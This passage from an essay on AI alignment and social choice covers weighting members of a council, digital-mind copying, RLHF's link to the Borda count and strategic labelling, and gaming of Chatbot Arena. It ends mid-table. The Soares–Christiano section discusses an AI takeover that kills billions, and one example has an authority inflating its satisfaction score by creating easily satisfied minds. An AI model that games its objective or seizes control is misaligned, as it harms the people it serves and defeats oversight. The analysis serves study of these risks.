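Alice and Bob start with half of the control each, and each passes it on according to their own scheme. Alice passes 10/22 of what she holds to Bob, and he passes a quarter of what he holds to her. Both now hold a different amount, so they do it again, and continue until the two flows are equal. If a is the share that Alice's scheme ends up with and b is the share that Bob's does, then

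10/22 × a = 1/4 × b, and a + b = 1,

which gives a = 11/31 and b = 20/31. Each scheme then distributes its share among all four beings. Alice's gives 5/31 to each human and 1/62 to each chicken, and Bob's gives 5/31 to everyone. Each human ends up with 10/31, or about 32%, and each chicken with 11/62, or about 18%.

The chickens get more than Alice wanted and less than Bob wanted, but the result favours Bob's scheme, which gets almost twice the weight of Alice's. A plain average of the two schemes would have given each chicken only about 15%. Bob's scheme gets more weight because he passes less to Alice than she passes to him. He does this out of concern for the chickens, but his scheme would have gained just as much weight if he had kept their part for himself.

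The chickens also had no vote. The essay calls this a cheat, because someone had to decide that the two humans' preferences counted and the chickens' didn't before the humans could bargain over whose preferences count. Bob, at least, has good reason to want the chickens included.

Suppose all four start with a quarter of the control. In each round, Alice passes 1/11 of hers to the chickens, Bob passes half of his, and the chickens pass nothing back.

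| Rounds | Each human holds | Each chicken holds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 1 | 17.6% | 32.4% |
| 2 | 12.4% | 37.6% |
| 5 | 4.3% | 45.7% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 49.2% |

Each round leaves a human with 31/44 of the control they had before. The flows balance only when the humans have none left to give, so the chickens end up with all of it. The rule moves control to whoever holds on to it, so this happens without the chickens plotting or misreporting what they want (though members also misreport, for other reasons).

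### Repairs to the council

The simplest fix is to deny a vote to members who care only about themselves. This restores the earlier result, in which the chickens still get what the humans give them. But the rule doesn't exclude members who are almost completely selfish. Suppose two members of a council divide their control equally among all three members, while the third, Eve, keeps 98% of hers and gives the others 1% each. Eve keeps her vote, and when the flows of control balance, she holds about 94% of the total.

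A stricter council could admit only those who hand over a sensible amount of their control. The author doubts this would stop an intelligent agent, which could predict how others would behave and hand its control to those who would use it as the agent itself would have.

The essay's next proposal is partial membership, which gives members votes in proportion to how much of their concern goes to others. The chickens score 0, Alice 12/22 and Bob 3/4. The score is a proxy for caring widely, but it fails for Carol and Dean, who care only about each other. All of their concern goes to someone else, so they each get a perfect score. If any other member cares about either of them, control flows to the pair and never leaves, as it did with the chickens. A ban on closed groups would catch Carol and Dean, but not a group that gives outsiders a little of its concern, as Eve did.

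The members could also stop after one round, and each human would keep 17.6%. The author accepts that the search for a balance causes the loss of control, but is reluctant to give it up because, at the balance point, nobody has to sacrifice more than anyone else to push for the weights they believe in. Without that balance, people whose views match the starting weights do better than the rest.

The last repair starts with small councils. Alice and Bob form one, with starting shares of 8/19 and 11/19 based on their partial-membership scores. They reach the same balance of 11/31 and 20/31, because the starting shares don't affect the result. Their council can then join others as a single voter. Carol and Dean can form a council too, but it can't become a stable part of a larger one. The author hopes such mergers would continue up to a "grandest council" of everyone willing to cooperate.

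This seems the most promising of the repairs, but the least worked out. The essay rejects a different scheme partly because its result depends on the order in which members act, yet it doesn't show that councils merging in a different order would reach the same result. It also doesn't explain how a council would recognise a pair slightly more open than Carol and Dean. The chickens still depend on the generosity of members who have votes.

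The essay doesn't consider a guaranteed minimum, so the following calculation is an addition to it. Suppose all four vote, but in each round the council takes a fifth of everyone's control and divides it equally. If h is what each human holds once the shares settle, then

h = 0.8 × 31/44 × h + 0.2 × 1/4,

so each human holds about 11.5% and each chicken about 38.5%. If the council redistributes half instead of a fifth, they hold about 19% and 31%. The chickens still have more than Bob thought they should, and far more than Alice did, but they no longer have everything.

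Every member gets the minimum, however, so a faction can gain influence by adding members. If two more chickens hatch and Alice and Bob treat them like the others, each human's share drops from 11.5% to 6.25%. Google's original method of ranking web pages, which passed importance along the links between them, had a similar minimum for every page. Site owners responded by setting up farms of nearly empty pages that all linked to the site they wanted to promote.

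### Copying

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider what would happen if some programs had minds whose interests mattered for their own sake. They assume that suitably designed software could be conscious, which is controversial. Most of the rules people use to share things out depend on humans reproducing slowly, whereas a program can copy itself as fast as someone can supply the hardware.

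The clearest case is voting, where a digital parent in the town would need only 26 copies of herself to change the result from Roads to Schools. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) tentatively conclude that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate their production.

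Welfare payments have the same problem. If every mind gets an equal basic income from a fixed budget, the payment shrinks as the copies multiply, until humans can't live on it. Paying whoever benefits most would be even worse for humans. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's examples, the energy that keeps one human alive for a month keeps ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life.

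They suggest several defences, and test them by asking what people would accept if humans had the same abilities. If anyone could get a baby every few minutes by tipping garden waste into a machine, governments would surely restrict it. They might require parents to post a bond large enough to support each child, or hand out a limited number of permits. A bond protects the welfare budget but not elections, since a rich candidate could afford to post bonds for many future voters. Permits help protect both, but they restrict the freedom to reproduce and give a lot of power to whoever issues them.

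A person who makes copies could instead have to share a single vote with them. The digital parent and her 26 copies would then have 1/27 of a vote each, and Roads would still win. This removes the incentive to make copies for extra votes, but it disadvantages the copies. It may be unclear at first whether an exact copy is a new person, but the copies will have different experiences from then on. The town may one day vote on whether to switch them off, and each copy would have only 1/27 of a vote even if its life matters as much as anyone else's.

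The town could go further and fix everyone's weight permanently. Each current resident would get one share, which they could divide among their heirs but never increase. Nobody would gain anything by copying themselves or recruiting newcomers. But an only child would inherit two shares from their parents, while four siblings would inherit half a share each. People who moved to the town later would have none. Any mistake in the original list would also be permanent, so if Alice and Bob had left out the chickens, the chickens' descendants would never have a vote either.

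### Strong wants

Weight can also depend on how much each being stands to gain or lose. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that this is a problem for utilitarians, who want to maximise total utility. He imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more from any sacrifice than people lose by making it, so a utilitarian would have to sacrifice everyone to it.

The town was safe from utility monsters because it capped ratings at 10. Without the cap, Even would have won if a single clinic patient had rated it 258 instead of 7. The council might suspect that patient of exaggerating, but Nozick's problem is that the rating could be accurate.

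Shulman and Bostrom prefer the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly good at turning resources into well-being, and describe several ways to make one. A digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in a calendar year. It might feel pleasures as intense as the worst pain. There was little selection pressure for humans to evolve such pleasures, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while a single meal can't improve them nearly as much. Or it might have wants that take almost no resources to satisfy, such as a wish for a particular red button to be pressed at least once.

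A shared objective can fail even when no member is trying to gain anything, because an authority that can create members with easily satisfied wants can improve its score without serving the members it already has. Suppose an authority must raise the average satisfaction of everyone under it, and the town's 1,000 residents average 6.40. If it creates 1,000 minds that want only the red button pressed, presses it, and counts each of them at 10, the average rises to 8.20, although no resident's life has improved. Raising the average that far by running the clinic well would have been much harder.

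*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that Shulman and Bostrom conflate one being that outweighs a human with many beings that do so collectively. The distinction matters when choosing a weighting rule. A cap on each member's weight stops a single being from dominating, but a million ordinary minds could still do so together. A limit on copying would prevent that, but it wouldn't constrain a single being with enormous weight.

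One way to cap each member's weight is to rescale everyone's utilities so that all have an equal say, however strongly they feel. Shulman and Bostrom see three faults in this. A digital thermostat, if it has preferences at all, might get as much weight as a person. Rescaling also ignores emotion, which people usually use to judge how much someone wants something. And it gives powerful agents no more weight than powerless ones, so the powerful may refuse to take part. Weights based on bargaining power would keep them in, but this comes close to accepting that might makes right, and it does nothing for the clinic's patients, who had nothing to trade. Some formulas for combining utilities can also limit what a utility monster gets, though they have other drawbacks.

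People could also refuse to create super-beneficiaries. If we have duties only to people who already exist, as some philosophers hold, we have no duty to create beings who would then have a claim on everything we own. But a strict version of this view also implies that we have no moral reason to protect future generations from climate change. Shulman and Bostrom expect most people to reject it for that reason.

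Bostrom and Shulman favour a compromise. Suppose super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of all resources and humans get 0.01%. For someone who wants to maximise total well-being, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the super-beneficiaries everything. For ordinary humans, it may be more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because digital minds could make the world so much richer that 0.01% would be a vast fortune. Bostrom and Shulman later suggested minimum shares, including a quadrillionth of the resources in the accessible universe for every person and perhaps 10% for present-day humanity as a whole.

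The compromise is attractive while nobody knows which side will have power, but the humans would have to rely on it after the other side had won. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold it. As with the parents' association, this would mean producing voters for how they will vote, but here the purpose is to protect a minority. Shulman and Bostrom also ask whether it is fair to design minds to consent.

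| What earns weight | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being a member | It is simple, and no member counts for more than another | Members copy themselves or recruit | The register grows quickly, and the new members vote alike |
| Wanting something strongly | Resources go where they do the most good | One being with huge wants takes everything | A few members get most of the budget, and everyone's stated wants grow |
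| Other members' concern | Members can speak up for those with no vote | Control collects with those who pass little on | The same group holds more after every round |
| A fixed endowment | Copying and recruiting gain nothing | Newcomers and large families lose out | Most of those affected by a decision have little or no say in it |

### Where concern for others comes from

All of these rules assume a builder who wants other beings to have a say. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues in *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* that an AI won't want this unless someone gives it that desire. In one of the post's parables, humans exploring the stars meet the Ant Queen's Horde, whose drones admit that they would gladly kill the humans for their resources if the humans weren't so powerful. When the humans ask whether all sentient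 beings don't naturally respect one another, the drones reply that this is "a you thing".

Soares would be happy with a future full of strange minds enjoying themselves in ways he couldn't understand. But the wish for aliens to get what they want is a human value, however generous, and the aliens needn't share it. An AI with complex goals might not share it either. In a second parable, such an AI burns every living thing for fuel and fills galaxies with endlessly varied puppet shows that nobody watches. *Cosmopolitan value* imagines an AI that turns everything into paperclips, and argues that people who fear it disagree with their critics over what such a universe would contain, not over how widely to extend concern.

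Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, accepted Soares's narrow claim when he replied to the post. He objected to a stronger claim that he thought it implied, that an AI would almost certainly care so little about humans that it would kill them all for their atoms. People care slightly about weaker creatures even when they have nothing to gain, and Christiano thinks humanity would use much more than a millionth of its resources to give such creatures what they want. Humans are the only intelligent minds we have observed, so he finds it strange to be confident that an AI would use less than a trillionth of its resources this way. Giving up so little would hardly put an AI at a competitive disadvantage, and developers train AI systems to imitate people and to behave kindly towards them. Christiano still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%.

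Soares agreed that a trillionth of an AI's resources might be enough for humans to have an enjoyable future, if the AI used them in exactly the right way. He doubted that it would, because there are many ways to satisfy a weaker creature's preferences and most of them go badly. For example, an AI that tried to satisfy a baby's preferences would have to decide whether to let the baby grow up. Soares suspected that even humans who met a young alien species would rather teach it the meaning of friendship than give it what it wanted. Someone else in the discussion asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness shouldn't also have a trillionth of cruelty. Christiano agreed that such motives were possible, but he had left them out of his argument.

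Christiano's argument is a good reason not to assume that an AI would have no concern for humans at all. But it relies on a single example, and a trillionth is a very small share. Bostrom and Shulman's quadrillionth for each person would give the eight billion people alive today about eight millionths of everything, which is eight million times as much as a trillionth. Christiano's argument gives no reason to expect an AI to give that much unless someone designs it to.

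Christiano also thought that Soares made helping sound harder than it is, since most people who want to help a creature will try something else if they find that it hates what they are doing. That is probably true of people, but it depends on whether they can find out what the creature wants.

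## Collecting preferences: what comparisons miss and who games them

We usually find out what people want by asking them, and the easiest useful question is which of two options they prefer. People can choose between two essays in seconds, without deciding whether either deserves a 6 or a 7. But a comparison doesn't show how strongly they prefer their choice, and people who know how their answers will be used may have reasons to give false ones.

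### What a comparison leaves out

For two options, the formula for noisy choice behind RLHF is known as the Bradley-Terry model. Someone picks x over y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−β(u(x) − u(y)))), where β is that person's sensitivity and utilities here run from 0 to 1. Take an invented population of users who disagree about two answers:

| | 60% of users | 40% of users | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
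| x | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| y | 0.5 | 1 | 0.70 |

The average user is almost twice as well off with y. At a sensitivity of 30, someone in the larger group picks x about 95% of the time and someone in the smaller group almost never does, so x wins about 57% of the comparisons. At a sensitivity of 10, someone in the larger group picks x only 73% of the time, so x wins about 44% of the comparisons and y comes out ahead. The winner changes at a sensitivity of about 16.

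Less reliable users therefore produce the better result. Someone who hardly cares about the difference between x and y will often pick the one they like slightly less, and the data reflect the strength of preferences only through these mistakes. At a sensitivity of 30, users make almost no such mistakes, so the comparisons show little more than how many users prefer each option.

The totals would look the same if every user rated x just 0.01 higher than y. At a sensitivity of 30, x would again win about 57% of the comparisons, but it would then be the right choice. Asking each user the same question many times would tell the two populations apart, because everyone in the second would vary their answers. But people remember their earlier answers, and the training data may contain only one anonymous answer from each person.

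### Why RLHF behaves like a Borda count

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the reward model as the utility function of a "mythical user" whose preferences best explain everybody's answers. Training finds this user by fitting scores so that each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. In the town, 55% of residents preferred Even to Roads and 60% preferred it to Schools, while the fitted scores predict 58% and 57%. Both predictions are wrong, but they add up to the same total as the real percentages.

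The share of its comparisons that an option wins is its Borda score, after the 18th-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. If r(x) is the fitted score of x, and μ(y) is how often y turns up as the other option, then matching wins means that

Borda(x) = the sum over all y of μ(y) / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))).

The right-hand side increases with r(x), so the option with the highest fitted score also has the highest Borda score. Gölz and colleagues credit this observation to Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If nothing constrains the training, RLHF therefore produces a model that always gives the Borda winner.

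An option's Borda score depends on what it is compared against. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three answers and two groups of equal size. The first group values the answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4, so the second answer has the highest average. It also wins the Borda count when the third answer makes up 2% of the answers people see. At 4%, the first answer wins, even though nobody's preferences have changed. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the example already assumes an unlimited amount.

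A compromise that nobody likes much can also win. In another of their examples, a third of users want long summaries and a third want short ones. Both groups value their favourite length at 4, medium at 1 and the opposite length at 0. The remaining third slightly prefer medium, valuing it at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short each average 1.33 and medium averages 1, but medium beats each of them in just over half of comparisons.

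Shirali and colleagues found the same pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They inferred how much Republicans, Democrats and everyone else valued each of the four answers from how often each group gave it. The Borda count put the third answer on the scale first, though it was every group's second or third choice, while "not at all likely" had the highest average utility. A moderate change in which answers were compared with each other changed the Borda winner. The utility estimates depend on a model of choice, so the survey is better evidence that the two methods disagree than that the average was right.

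### How much utility a method can lose

Distortion measures the damage as a worst case, the ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility a method delivers. When x wins in the invented population, the ratio is 0.70 to 0.36, or about 1.9, and some populations do much worse. Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user answers one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

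(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

This comes to 1.08 at a sensitivity of 1, 5 at a sensitivity of 10, and 15 at a sensitivity of 30. The formula is the ratio of two slopes. When two options are almost equal, a small gain in utility raises an option's chance of winning at a rate of β/4, or 2.5 at a sensitivity of 10. At that same sensitivity, raising the gap from 0 to 1 adds only about 0.5 to the chance, because it starts at 0.5 and cannot exceed 1. Weak preferences therefore count for up to five times as much per unit of utility as the strongest ones.

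An example shows why the loss is unavoidable. Suppose the sensitivity is 10, and 4.8% of users rate one answer at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else rates that answer at 0 and all the others at 0.01. The first answer has an average utility of about 0.048, five times that of any other. But groups of these sizes make every comparison split evenly, so no amount of comparison data can show which answer is the special one. A method can do no better than pick at random, and if there are enough answers, it will nearly always pick a wrong one.

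If each user answers several comparisons, an elaborate method could look for the people who always pick the same answer. The limit still applies to RLHF, which doesn't do this, and to most voting rules that theorists consider reasonable. Shirali and colleagues show that linking each answer to just one other from the same person allows a partial correction, with some loss of anonymity.

Nash learning from human feedback does as well as the limit allows. Instead of scoring answers, it looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat on average in direct comparisons. (If every mixture is permitted, this is the voting rule called maximal lotteries.) The mixture it chooses therefore at least ties with the permitted mixture that has the highest average utility, and an option that ties with the best can't be worse by more than the ratio of the two slopes.

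| Method | Guaranteed distortion at a sensitivity of 10 | If the model must stay close to its starting point |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | 5, the lowest possible | 5 |
| RLHF | Somewhere above 5, and at most 25 | Can grow exponentially with sensitivity |

The last column matters because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from the one they started with. They measure this distance as KL divergence, which grows as the two models' probabilities for the same answers differ more. Gölz and colleagues construct a case where this limit makes RLHF less safe, although one might expect it to help.

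In a numerical example, one user in a thousand rates answer b at 1 and answers a and c at 0. Everyone else rates c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Nearly all the comparisons pit a or b against c. Because of its few supporters, b wins about 0.10% of the time, while a wins only 0.06%, so b gets a higher score than a. This does no harm as long as the model can give c, which scores highest.

Now suppose that the starting model gives a and b half the time each and almost never gives c. The constraint prevents training from moving to c but allows it to move between a and b, and it moves to b. Training lowers the average utility from 0.05 to 0.001, although 0.1 was possible. This example depends on people comparing answers that the starting model almost never gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared answers are sampled from the starting model.

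### Why people misreport

Ratings record how much people care, and honest ratings would have made y the winner. But they also give people a reason to exaggerate. If the town's 150 clinic patients had rated Even at 10 and the other two plans at 0, Even would have beaten Roads, the winner under honest ratings, by 6.60 to 6.10. The drivers and parents could then do the same for their own favourites. Once everybody gives their favourite a 10 and the rest a 0, the averages are 4.5 for Roads, 4.0 for Schools and 1.5 for Even. These are the sizes of the three groups in hundreds, so the ratings now give no more information than a show of hands would.

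A rule is strategyproof if no participant can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that if voters can rank the options in any order and at least three of the options can win, the only strategyproof voting rule is a dictatorship, where one particular voter's favourite always wins.

Suppose a committee of three drivers, three parents and one patient chooses a plan by counting first choices, and ties go to Roads. The drivers vote for Roads and the parents vote for Schools. The patient likes Even best, then Schools, then Roads. If she votes for Even, the drivers and parents tie and she gets Roads, her last choice. If she votes for Schools, it wins by four votes to three. The committee could change its rule to prevent this, but the theorem guarantees that under any new rule short of dictatorship, someone could gain from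 a false vote in some other situation.

The theorem doesn't cover choices between only two plans, where a majority vote gives nobody a reason to lie. It also doesn't establish how often voters can gain by lying, and the patient had to know about the tie to do so. A rule that uses chance can avoid a fixed dictator, for instance by adopting the favourite of a randomly drawn voter.

### The price of honest answers

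*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) extends the theorem to the people who label training data. In its simplest example, one labeller cares only about one feature of an answer, say detail, and another cares only about a second, say warmth. The first answer scores ½ on both features, and the second scores ¾ on detail and nothing on warmth. A method that maximises total utility picks the first answer, which is worth ½ to each labeller. If the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes detail, the method picks the second answer, which is worth ¾ to her and nothing to the other labeller.

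The damage can be much greater. In another of the paper's cases, a single labeller claims to care enormously about a feature that matters to nobody. The method switches to an answer full of that feature, which is worth almost nothing to the group and only a tiny amount to her.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k labellers, any method that completely prevents this (a strategyproof method) can end up with as little as 1/k of the best achievable utility. For example, letting one of 100 labellers decide everything is strategyproof, but that labeller's favourite may be worth 1 to them and nothing to anyone else, while their second choice is worth almost 1 to all 100.

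They therefore restrict the problem to cases where the developer can adjust each feature of the answers independently, and for each feature they use the median of the labellers' weights. Someone who already wants more warmth than the median gains nothing by claiming to want even more, because the median depends only on how many people are on each side of it. Claiming to want less could only move the median further from what they want. Since the developer has to estimate the weights from comparisons, a small incentive to lie remains, but it shrinks as each labeller completes more comparisons.

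Kleine Buening and colleagues also report that the result approaches the best achievable as the number of labellers and comparisons grows. That can only be true if the median labeller resembles the average one. In the invented population, 60% prefer x by 0.1 and 40% prefer y by 1. The median preference is 0.1 in favour of x, however many people the developer asks, while the average is 0.34 in favour of y. Using the median stops people from exaggerating because it gives no extra weight to strong preferences, including sincere ones.

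Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about ordinary RLHF in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. They find that pooling everybody's answers is strategyproof if labellers always choose what they prefer and the training questions match those the model will face. The trained model then behaves, on average, as if it drew a labeller at random for each question and followed that person's choice. A labeller's answer matters only when she is drawn, and in that case she wants the model to follow her true preference.

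The two results are compatible because they concern different methods. Kleine Buening and colleagues studied methods that estimate each person's utilities separately before combining them, so exaggerating a preference can affect the result. The model in Wojtowicz and colleagues keeps giving different answers in roughly the proportions that people chose them. If a developer trains the model until it always gives the top-scoring answer, the method becomes a Borda count again and people have a reason to misreport, as *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out.

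A random labeller would pick x 60% of the time and y 40%, for an average utility of about 0.50. This is better than always giving x and worse than always giving y. In the worst case the loss has no limit, because a few people with a lot at stake are rarely drawn. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested the method on people's choices about kidney allocation, charitable food distribution, trolley problems and chatbot answers. It lost only a limited share of the achievable utility in these tests, since none of the four data sets had a small group with strong preferences opposed to the mild preferences of nearly everyone else.

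### Chatbot Arena

Candidates can also game a vote, even when every voter is honest. On the website Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), visitors type a request, see answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into Bradley-Terry scores and publishes a ranking, which developers use in their advertising. Gölz and colleagues note that their results for the Borda count also apply to this ranking, so the top model may serve the average user much worse than a lower-ranked one.

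*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which has its own models in the ranking. They found that some developers tested several unreleased variants at once and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

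This helps even if all the variants are equally good, because every score is partly luck. If 27 copies of one model each get a score with a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tried it with two copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097. They also simulated larger numbers of variants, and reported a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in a summary but about 50 points from 20 in the main text. These two figures are hard to reconcile.

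LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, which Singh and colleagues assumed. LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and expects it to vanish as new votes arrive. It also points out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error. That is a good reason not to read much into the gap between them, but it doesn't excuse publishing only the best score, because choosing the highest score lets random error raise the published rating.

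LMArena is right that new votes remove the part of the gain that comes from luck, but the part that comes from picking whichever variant voters like best remains. In the case of Llama 4, LMArena said that Meta had entered a version customised for human preference and should have made this clearer, in a statement quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2025). The ordinary version did much worse when Meta submitted it, according to The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*.

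According to The Decoder, LMArena considers it good to help developers satisfy millions of people's preferences. That would be true if votes captured everything people want from a model, but each vote is a quick judgement of two answers. Developers can win votes with answers that please people without helping them, or even by manipulating users.

Access to the votes is another advantage. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the site's data, while 83 models that anyone can download and run shared 29.7%. When they raised the proportion of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that the gain may not carry over to its ranking, because ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and a language model as the judge. Scores on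 the two correlate at 98.6%, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena data.

The site has since tightened its rules. It has publicly logged changes to its scoring method since September 2025 (LMArena, 2025). It also makes developers confirm in writing that the model they tested is the one they will release, and it removes a model that differs or isn't publicly available within two weeks of its score (Arena, 2026). These rules deal with the confusion over Llama 4, but they still let a developer choose the best of many variants.

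Singh and colleagues had asked LMArena to publish every score, including those of private variants. LMArena instead promised to state openly that any developer may test several variants. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. The ranking lists only generally available models, so it omits the scores of discarded variants. LMArena earns its revenue by selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies (LMArena, 2026), which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the developers it ranks.

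### Signs of distorted preferences

Researchers at MIT and IBM Research found that deleting 2 of 57,477 votes changed which model came first in Chatbot Arena, according to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*. In both of these odd votes, a leading model had lost to a much weaker one, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. The two leaders, both versions of GPT-4, must have been nearly tied, so their order mattered little, and the researchers had to search the whole data set to find the right votes to delete. But a ranking that two votes can change is also easy to change on purpose. MT-bench, which uses 80 carefully designed questions and expert judges, was more robust, and changing its top model required removing 92 of its 3,355 judgements.

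Some distortion leaves no sign in the comparisons. When 4.8% of users care a great deal about one answer and every contest still splits evenly, the developer can find out only by asking how much people care, which gives them a chance to exaggerate. Other kinds are easier to spot:

| Sign | Likely cause | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The winner changes when people see different pairs | A Borda count among people who disagree | Give the pairs different weights and fit the scores again |
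| Fitted scores get many direct contests wrong | Groups with different preferences, treated as one person | Link answers from the same person and fit each group separately |
| Ratings pile up at the two ends of the scale | Exaggeration | Compare them with ratings from a survey that decides nothing |
| One labeller's answers change the outcome | An overstated preference, or a real one that nobody else shares | Leave out each labeller in turn, then talk to the one who matters |
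| A model's score drops after its release | The developer published a lucky result or released a different model | Collect new votes on the released version |
| A model's score rises while its results elsewhere stay flat | Training aimed at the voters | Test it on new questions with different judges |

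## Combining preferences: sums, products, minimums and separate domains

Even if all 1,000 residents answer honestly, the town still needs a rule for combining their preferences into one budget. Averaging their ratings is only one option. Two theorems from economics narrow the choice. John Harsanyi's is the main technical argument for adding utilities, while Kenneth Arrow's shows how little a rule can achieve if it uses only rankings.

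### Harsanyi's argument for adding up

Harsanyi proved in 1955 that an authority must maximise a weighted sum of people's utilities if four conditions hold. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues set them out:

- Each person obeys von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, even when choosing between gambles.
- The authority obeys the same axioms.
- If everyone prefers one option or gamble to another, so does the authority.
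- Everyone agrees on how likely each outcome is.

The authority's utility for any outcome x must then be

U(x) = w₁U₁(x) + w₂U₂(x) + … + wₙUₙ(x),

where the weights are fixed and don't depend on x.

An example shows why other rules fail. Suppose policy P is worth 10 to Omar and 0 to Ruth, Q is worth 0 to Omar and 10 to Ruth, and R is worth 4 to each. A coin toss between P and Q gives each of them 5 on average, so both prefer the toss to R. An authority that cares only about the worst-off person in each outcome values P and Q at 0 and R at 4, so it values the toss at 0 and imposes R.

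The authority could instead judge each option by the worst-off person's average prospects, and then it would choose the toss. But if the coin favoured Omar, Ruth's prospects would drop to 0 and the authority would want to toss again. This breaks the axioms, because someone who obeys them never values a gamble above its best outcome. A sum avoids both problems, since P, Q and the toss are all worth 10 and R is worth 8. The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that a sum treats tossing a coin as equal to handing the prize to one person, when the toss is fairer. Anyone who agrees with him has to give up one of the conditions.

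The theorem doesn't supply the weights. Doubling every number in Omar's utility function describes his choices just as well, but has the same effect as doubling his weight. So "equal weights" means nothing until the builder has put everyone on a common scale. Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a person who is equally likely to turn out to be anyone, and who would therefore want the highest average utility. But that person would already need to know how to compare Omar's gains with Ruth's.

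The condition about beliefs is easy to overlook. Suppose the parents think there is an 80% chance that the number of schoolchildren will rise, and the drivers think there is an 80% chance that it will fall. The council could give a spare £1 million to schools if the number rises and to roads if it falls. Each group then expects £800,000 on average, so both prefer this plan to an equal split, which would give them £500,000 each. If each pound is worth the same to either group, an equally weighted sum gives the same total for both plans, whatever the council believes. To follow the unanimous preference, the council would have to promise more weight to whichever group turned out to be right, as Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell showed in 2017.

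### What Arrow's theorem rules out

Rankings cause a different problem, which Korinek and Balwit (2022) trace in *Aligned with Whom?* to the Marquis de Condorcet. He noticed in 1785 that majority votes can form a cycle, so that whichever option is chosen, a majority would prefer another. The town's drivers rank Roads first, then Even, then Schools, and the clinic's patients rank Even first, then Schools, then Roads. Suppose the parents, who put Schools first, now prefer Roads to Even. Roads then beats Even by 850 votes to 150, Even beats Schools by 600 to 400, and Schools beats Roads by 550 to 450.

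Arrow proved in 1950 that no way of combining rankings is free of such trouble. Suppose that two or more people rank three or more options in any order they like, and a rule turns their rankings into a single complete ranking without cycles. The rule can't meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers X to Y, the group's ranking puts X above Y.
- The group's order of X and Y depends only on how each person orders X and Y.
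- There is no dictator, whose preferences the group's ranking always follows.

The Borda count breaks the condition about X and Y, because an option's score depends on what else is on the list.

A builder can avoid the theorem in several ways, such as by using utilities on a common scale, which contain more information than rankings. Korinek and Balwit warn that even a sum of utilities can lead to a result that is worse for everyone. That can happen when people's beliefs differ, as with the spare £1 million. But it can't happen if the group is fixed, its members share the same beliefs and every weight is positive, because the sum then rises whenever everybody gains.

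Another way is to ask a simpler question, one whose options lie along a line. If each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite, the median favourite never loses a majority vote. Suppose Omar wants £2 million for the clinic, Ruth wants £3 million and their neighbour Lena wants £7 million. The median is £3 million, and it would stay there if Lena exaggerated and asked for £9 million. The possible budgets for three services don't lie along a line, so cycles can return.

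Korinek and Balwit suggest giving up the complete ranking and having an AI system follow society's preferences only where almost everybody agrees, for example that saving lives is good. With three options, requiring more than two thirds of the votes is enough to prevent a cycle, because each voter can agree with at most two of the cycle's three steps. In the town, only the preference for Roads over Even passes this test. The system would not choose Even while Roads was available, but it would have no instructions for choosing between Roads and Schools. Larger groups also tend to agree on less, so the method gives less guidance as the number of people affected grows.

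The essay *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?* suggests that people may agree on more when the question is more abstract. Someone who loves pizza and hates seafood wants different meals from someone with the opposite tastes, but both want tasty food. A reader replied that this helps little, because somebody still has to decide what to cook.

### Three residents, four rules

Builders who do have utilities on a common scale can still combine them in different ways. In this invented example, Omar, Ruth and Lena have to choose between three policies:

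| Policy | Omar | Ruth | Lena | Sum | Product | Minimum | Median |
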